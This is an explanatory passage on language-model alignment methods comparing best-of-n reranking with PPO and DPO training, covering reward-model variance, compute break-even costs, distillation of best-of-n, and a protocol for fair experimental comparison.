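Multiplying all the scores by a constant is a simple way to increase low variance, but training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples, and rescaling amplifies the noise in that estimate along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern. Another possible remedy is to train reward models to leave larger margins, and the paper cites Qin and colleagues' work as an example. Testing whether their method helps in this way would require training policies with it.

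A reward model can also suit one policy and not another, because the variance of its scores depends on which answers the policy gives. If it scores one answer very differently from the rest, and policy A often gives that answer while policy B almost never does, its scores vary a lot for A and hardly at all for B. In a second set of experiments, with several language models and four public reward models, the best reward model changed from one starting model to another. High variance wasn't enough by itself. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the ground truth reward did not rise to match.

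### Do better best-of-n results predict better PPO models?

Ivison and colleagues tested this by using their four reward models for both best-of-16 and PPO. The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of datasets. The policy had 13 billion parameters. The best-of-16 averages cover only the tests that required long answers, while the PPO averages cover all 11 tests, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to a reference model's.

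| Reward model | Best-of-16 average (gain over starting model) | PPO average | PPO on GSM8K (%) | PPO on AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 56.9 (+5.8) | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 58.3 (+7.3) | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 61.1 (+10.3) | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 60.6 (+9.5) | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The same reward model came first under both best-of-16 and PPO, but the one that did worst under best-of-16 came second under PPO. The averages span 4.2 points under best-of-16 and only 1.2 under PPO. Ivison and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to turn a better reward model into a better policy.

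Part of the difference in spread probably comes from the tests. The PPO average includes multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, on which preference training made almost no difference with any dataset, so including them reduces the reward model's effect on the average. On the two individual tests in the table, the PPO models differed by 6 to 7 points. Four reward models are also too few to show how closely the two rankings agree in general.

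Differences in prompts are another possible explanation. In best-of-n, the reward model scores answers to the test prompts, whereas in PPO it scores answers to training prompts and the policy then has to generalize to the test prompts. The PPO runs in the table trained on UltraFeedback prompts. When Ivison and colleagues trained on GSM8K's own training problems instead, the best result with a 70-billion-parameter reward model reached 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% for the starting model. A poor PPO result can therefore come from unsuitable training prompts, even if the reward model and optimizer are both sound.

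*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four on most of its questions. Across 113 reward models, scores on this benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average results under best-of-16, where all the reward models chose from the same policy's answers.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting PPO results. Malik and colleagues trained PPO models with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models led to worse results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 led to similar PPO results, close to the 60.3 of a comparable DPO model.

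That pattern held only when the reward model and the policy started from the same model. Results were much worse when they started from different models, even though both descended from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from PPO's. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores were mismatched in this way. Malik and colleagues tried a smaller KL penalty when the starting models differed, but the gap remained, and they did not identify its cause.

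Best-of-16 results followed the benchmark closely and PPO results did not, so a high best-of-n score is weak evidence that a reward model will train a good policy. The score does help rule out very poor reward models. When best-of-n works and PPO fails, researchers should check for a mismatch between the reward model and the policy before blaming PPO.

### The limit set by the starting model

Best-of-n can return only what the starting model writes. If that model gives a good answer with probability p, then n samples contain at least one good answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. However good the reward model is, a 90% chance of getting at least one good answer requires about 230 samples if p is 1%, about 2,300 if p is 0.1%, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million.

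Training can get around the limit by improving the separate choices that make up an answer. Suppose a good answer depends on 20 independent choices, and the starting model gets each one right 80% of the time, so it gets all 20 right in 1.2% of its answers. If training raises the rate for each choice to 95%, the trained model gets all 20 right 36% of the time, and best-of-n with a perfect reward model needs about 38 samples from the starting model to match that. With 60 choices, the trained model gets them all right only 4.6% of the time, but best-of-n needs about 31,000 samples to match it, because the starting model almost never gets all 60 right.

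Ivison and colleagues found that their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even when the prompt gave no example of doing so. A best-of-n control could miss the effect of such a change, because it can choose an answer with written reasoning only if one of the samples has it, and it can't make the starting model reason more often or more reliably.

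Reinforcement learning is also partly limited by what the policy samples. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* points out that if a model always gives the same answer, it adds nothing new to its preference data, however many rounds it trains for. The paper adds a bonus for answers unlike those the model has already tried. After three rounds, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate was 2.4 points higher than with ordinary online DPO for a Llama 3 model and 4.7 points higher for a Zephyr model. Policies trained in rounds can gradually reach answers that were once too rare to sample, because each round starts from a changed distribution, whereas best-of-n always draws from the original one.

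## How can the comparison be fair when best-of-n spends more at inference?

The comparison is fair as long as the conclusion accounts for the difference in inference compute. Best-of-64 generates and scores 64 answers to every prompt, while a PPO model generates one. If people prefer the best-of-64 answers, then reranking the starting model's samples with the reward model evidently selects better answers than PPO training has taught the model to generate. That doesn't mean a company should serve best-of-64 to its users.

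Gui and colleagues call the comparison "not fully fair" because of the extra samples. Malik and colleagues prefer to see best-of-n as inference-time scaling, which uses more computation on each answer to improve it. Like their co-author Lambert, they still accept some comparisons with PPO, noting for example that researchers can measure the KL divergence of best-of-n just as they can for a trained policy. That is a fairly weak reason, since equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization. A better reason is that best-of-n helps separate the reward model's faults from the optimizer's, however much computation it uses.

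### The cost of one answer

Suppose generating an answer takes g units of compute and scoring it takes s. A trained model then uses g per query, and best-of-n uses n(g + s). If the reward model is as large as the policy, scoring takes about as many arithmetic operations as generating. Scoring is usually much faster, though, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once but has to generate them one by one.

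Long prompts reduce the ratio of best-of-n's compute to that of a single answer, because the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every sample. With a 1,000-token prompt and 200-token answers, the model processes 1,200 tokens for one answer and 4,200 for 16. If scoring doubles the 4,200, best-of-16 processes 8,400 tokens, seven times as many as a single answer.

Best-of-n can generate its n samples in parallel, so users don't have to wait n times as long. But Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that a system with fixed hardware still produces only 1/n as many answers.

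A larger model is another way to spend the same computation. One answer from WebGPT's 175B model costs about as much as 13 from its 13B model. Nakano and colleagues compared combinations of model size and n, and found that some reranking, but not too much, usually made the best use of a given inference budget. For their main evaluations they chose three combinations that were efficient for their cost:

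| Model size | n | Parameters × n (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 4 | 3 |
| 13 billion | 16 | 208 |
| 175 billion | 64 | 11,200 |

The last column roughly measures the compute needed to generate an answer. Each row uses 50 to 70 times as much as the one above it, and most of the increase comes from the larger model, since n only quadruples. Best-of-64 with the smallest model would have been a poor use of compute, so a baseline with a small model and a very large n may be a poor guide to what the same amount of compute could achieve.

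### When does training pay for itself?

Training costs a lot once and then saves money on every query. If training costs T, the two methods have cost the same after

$$Q^{*} = \frac{T}{n(g+s) - g}$$

queries. The cost of the reward model doesn't appear, because both best-of-n and PPO need one.

Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days (27.6 million GPU-seconds) to train their 6.7B model with reinforcement learning. They don't report GPU time per query, so the table uses assumed values of 0.5 GPU-seconds to generate an answer and 0.05 to score it.

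| n | Extra GPU-seconds per query (assumed) | Queries to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 16.3 million |
| 16 | 8.3 | 3.3 million |
| 64 | 34.7 | 800,000 |
| 1,024 | 562.7 | 49,000 |

A service with a million queries a day would pass the break-even point for best-of-16 on its fourth day. A researcher with 500 test prompts would stay far below it, since even best-of-64 would take about 5 GPU-hours, compared with 7,680 for the reinforcement learning. Best-of-n can therefore take very little compute as a baseline even when it would take far too much for a product.

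The result depends heavily on T. AlpacaFarm's PPO run reached its peak in less than two hours on eight GPUs, or at most 57,600 GPU-seconds. With the same assumed compute per query, the savings over best-of-16 would offset that training within about 7,000 queries. Tuning raises T, since a team that needs ten PPO runs to find good settings has to count the compute for all ten.

Developers may also have to repeat training. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, a policy has to be retrained, whereas best-of-n needs only an updated reward model. A trained policy then has to reach the break-even point before the next update.

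In a comparison with DPO, the compute used to train the reward model counts toward best-of-n's total, so T becomes the training compute for DPO minus that for the reward model. If DPO takes less compute to train than the reward model, it uses less in total from the first query.

The formula also assumes the two systems' answers are equally good. If best-of-n gives better answers, the developer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra cost.

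### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Developers can avoid most of the inference compute by distilling best-of-n into a model that, like a PPO model, needs only one sample per query.

Expert iteration, which fine-tunes on the winning answers, is the simplest version. With unlimited data it would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, but in practice it has done poorly. In AlpacaFarm, its human win rate was only 1.4 points above the starting model's. Gui and colleagues also saw only a marginal improvement, which they attribute to inefficient use of data. Best-of-8 yields one training example and discards seven answers that also contain information about what to avoid. Amini and colleagues tried the method with n from 10 to 600 and found that it moved too far from the starting model for the reward it gained.

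Amini and colleagues' own method, variational best-of-n, uses reinforcement learning instead. Its objective follows from the best-of-n distribution in a few steps.

1. Let F(y) be the quantile of answer y among the starting model's answers, written u in the earlier derivation. When no single answer is very likely, best-of-n returns y with probability

$$\pi_{\text{bon}}(y) \approx n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

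2. The trained policy π should be as close as possible to this distribution. Amini and colleagues measure closeness by the KL divergence of π from π_bon. Substituting the formula for π_bon gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{bon}}) \approx \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log F(y)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

3. The term log n doesn't depend on the policy, so training can ignore it. Dividing the rest by n − 1 leaves

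$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log F(y)] - \frac{1}{n-1}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the usual PPO objective, with log F as the reward and a KL penalty of β = 1/(n − 1).

4. Before training starts, a program samples M answers to each prompt from the starting model and scores them. The share of those scores below an answer's own score is the estimate of F.

5. PPO then trains the policy with these estimates in place of the raw scores.

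An answer that beats 10% of the starting model's answers receives a reward of −2.30. The reward rises to −0.69 for an answer that beats half of them, −0.11 for 90%, and −0.01 for 99%. The reward therefore mainly penalizes poor answers. It can never rise above zero, so an answer with a hugely inflated score gains almost nothing over one that beats 99%.

F depends only on the order of the scores, so the new objective, like best-of-n, is unaffected by their scale. In principle, this also avoids the slow training that closely spaced scores can cause in ordinary PPO.

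Because n only sets the strength of the penalty, raising it doesn't require more samples, but it does require a more accurate estimate of F near the top. Half of the answers that best-of-100 returns come from the top 0.7% of the starting model's answers, and a sample of 200 contains only one or two that good. Amini and colleagues smooth their estimates by fitting a curve to them.

The extra computation is modest. In a test on movie reviews, training took as long as ordinary PPO, and preparing 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on one GPU. More samples generally helped, but 32 gave competitive results.

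### How close do the imitators come?

Amini and colleagues first trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as both the reward model and the judge. They trained about 32 models with each method, at different strengths of optimization, and picked out the ones that no other trained model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Variational best-of-n accounted for 50% of these models, DPO for 42% and PPO for 4%. When they used average reward instead of win rate, PPO's share rose to 33% and DPO's fell to 10%.

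Best-of-n itself did even better. Its lead on win rate was almost certain in advance, because the same reward model selected its responses and scored the comparisons, and best-of-n is near-optimal by that measure.

Their summarization test is more informative because the reward model that judged the summaries had 6.9 billion parameters, while the policy and the reward model used in training had 2.8 billion each. They set n to 100 and sampled from every trained model at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate against the starting model at every temperature, and variational best-of-n came closest to it. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about level at 0.75 and 1. The results appear only as graphs. PPO ran with a single KL penalty, so better tuning might have changed the order.

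The judge's scores for summaries of one Reddit post give some idea of the differences. In the post, a woman worries that she and her boyfriend have become boring.

| Method | Score at temperature 0.25 | Score at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.83 | 3.08 |
| PPO | 4.88 | 4.59 |
| Variational best-of-n | 7.39 | 6.79 |
| Best-of-100 | 7.14 | 9.18 |

At temperature 0.5, best-of-100 chose a 37-word summary, about twice as long as the one from variational best-of-n. At temperature 0.25, its summary mentioned an activity that wasn't in the post and stopped mid-sentence, but the reward model still scored it well above PPO's. Reward models are inexpensive to use, but they can give high scores to summaries with faults that a person would notice immediately.

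*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same reward, log F, and adds expert iteration's loss to the objective. In its summarization experiments, the mixture matched the best-of-n distribution better overall than either part did alone. The method also avoids choosing a large n in advance, because applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4. Ten such rounds would amount to best-of-1,024. The practical version updates the model being imitated a little at every training step and needs only three samples per prompt, one from the policy and two from the model it imitates. The policy's answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of the others and zero otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is log 0.5, or about −0.69, which equals log F.

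With Google's Gemma 7B, the method reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. This held for all four KL penalties tried with REINFORCE, which ranged from 0.001 to 1. Google also used the method to train several public Gemma models. However, the main experiments don't report the trained model's win rate against best-of-n itself, so they don't show how much of best-of-n's quality the model kept.

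Gui and colleagues make use of the losing answers too. Their method, BoNBoN, takes the best and the worst of n samples and combines two losses. One raises the probability of the best answer, as expert iteration does. The other trains the model to favor the best answer over the worst by the same margin as best-of-n would. Relative to the starting model, best-of-n increases the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities by an average of

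$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

which is 18.2 for n = 8. The target depends only on n, so there is no penalty to tune. Used alone, the second loss lets the model cheat by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the probability tended to move to very long answers, and that adding the first loss prevented this.

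On dialogue prompts, a BoNBoN model trained with n = 8 won about 85% of comparisons with the starting model. Best-of-8 would win 88.9% by the formula, so one sample from the trained model did about as well as the best of nearly six from the starting model. DPO and a related method, IPO, needed nearly twice the average answer length to reach a comparable win rate. But the same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the comparisons, so the 85% reflects how well the model imitated best-of-n more than how good its answers were. Gui and colleagues also did not test PPO.

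Amini and colleagues also tested BoNBoN and found it much weaker. Only 4% to 7% of the best movie-review models came from BoNBoN, and at high temperatures its summaries scored close to the starting model's or worse. The two teams used different tasks and reward models, and each found its own method best. Distillation clearly worked better than plain expert iteration in these experiments, but they don't establish how much it improves on a well-tuned PPO run.

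### Training a policy that will be reranked

If a developer plans to rerank answers, the policy should be good at producing at least one excellent answer among several. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this less likely by reducing the variety of answers. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) tests the kind of objective that Nakano and colleagues suggested, which rewards the best of several samples, on programming problems where the reward is the share of unit tests that a program passes.

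After a 7-billion-parameter coding model was trained with GRPO, the chance that a single program passed every test rose from 21.1% to 25.7% on the CodeContests dataset. The chance that at least one of 128 programs did so fell from 54.1% to 51.6%.

Their alternative is to maximize max@k, the average of the highest reward among k samples. The training algorithm draws a group of answers and credits each answer with the sum of the highest rewards in all the subsets of size k that contain it. The counting is the same as in WebGPT's estimator, so the algorithm can calculate the credits without listing the subsets. For example, suppose the answers are four programs that pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2, which gives six possible pairs. The table shows each program's credit divided by the number of pairs, and then how far its reward under each method is above or below that method's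 average for the group.

| Tests passed | Max@2 credit | Max@2 credit minus average | Ordinary reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| 20% | 0.28 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.33 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 100% | 0.50 | +0.15 | +0.58 |

Ordinary training would reinforce the program that passes half the tests, because it is better than average. Max@2 training slightly discourages it, because it rarely adds anything when a better program is available. The two worst programs get the same credit, so the policy is less likely to stop making risky attempts that usually fail.

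Bagirov and colleagues also adjust the credits for answers from a slightly older version of the policy, because GRPO and PPO usually make several updates with each batch of samples. They trained on groups of eight answers and tested with up to 128. Each score below is the average share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs, selected using those same tests.

| Training | CodeContests, one sample | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one sample | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
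|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary, one epoch | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Max@k, one epoch | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |
| Ordinary, four epochs | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |

Max@k training raised the best-of-128 score above the original model's on all five datasets tested, by 0.008 to 0.091. On CodeContests, it produced somewhat worse single samples than an equally long run of ordinary training, but slightly better results with 128 samples. On LiveCodeBench, four epochs of ordinary training did better than one epoch of max@k, so longer training may be a simpler way to get a similar gain.

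These results may not carry over to preference learning. The unit tests both define a good program and select the best one, so selection can't go wrong in this experiment. A learned reward model makes mistakes, and a policy trained to produce occasional very high scores could produce the answers that the reward model overrates most.

### How to run a fair comparison

The following protocol covers the problems that have made published comparisons hard to interpret.

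1. Give both methods the same starting model and the same reward model. Otherwise a better starting point or newer preference data could explain the result, as in Bai and colleagues' rough comparison. The reward model and the policy should also come from the same model, because the kind of mismatch that Malik and colleagues found to hurt PPO tilts the comparison toward best-of-n.

2. Use a judge that played no part in selection or training. The selecting reward model's own scores give best-of-n a high win rate whatever their quality. People are the best judges. A reward model trained on separate comparisons is a cheaper substitute, but people should check a sample of its verdicts on the selected answers.

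3. Tune both methods, on prompts kept apart from the final test. PPO needs several KL penalties and stopping points, since one bad setting can drop it below the starting model. Best-of-n needs a sampling temperature that balances the quality of individual answers against their variety. The trained model's temperature matters too, as it did in Amini and colleagues' summarization test.

4. Report a curve over n, from 1 to at least 64. A single value may lie before the peak or well past it, and a reader can't tell which. With WebGPT's estimator, the curve costs little more than its last point. If the curve has a peak, the researcher should choose n on the tuning prompts, since picking the highest point on the test prompts rewards luck.

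5. Control for answer length. Stiennon and colleagues found that doing so lowered people's preference for their PPO summaries over the reference summaries by about 5 points. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7B PPO and supervised models. Reranking and training can lengthen answers by different amounts, so a comparison should report average lengths and estimate the win rate for answers of equal length.

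6. Calculate the uncertainty over prompts. Sixty-four samples from one prompt are not 64 independent tests, because some prompts suit one method better than the other. With one judgment on each of 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 4.4 points, and a margin of 3 points takes about 1,070 prompts. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt can reduce the margin if they face a common opponent. PPO also needs more than one training run, since a margin calculated from prompts says nothing about whether a second run would turn out the same.

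7. Report results at equal inference cost as well as at each method's best. The best results show how good the answers can get, and the equal-cost results show what a user gets for the same money. Four comparisons cover most purposes:

| Comparison | Inference cost | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model and starting model, one sample each | Equal | How much training improves a single answer |
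| Trained model with one sample, starting model with best-of-n | Best-of-n costs more | Whether selection alone can match training |
| Trained model and starting model, both with best-of-n | Equal | Whether training still helps once the system reranks |
| PPO and distilled best-of-n, one sample each | Equal | Which training objective works better |

The comparison should count the compute used to score answers, and it should report the training compute and how many queries it takes for the trained model's savings at inference to offset it. If a larger model is available, the equal-compute results should include it too, because a single answer from it may beat the best of many from a smaller model.
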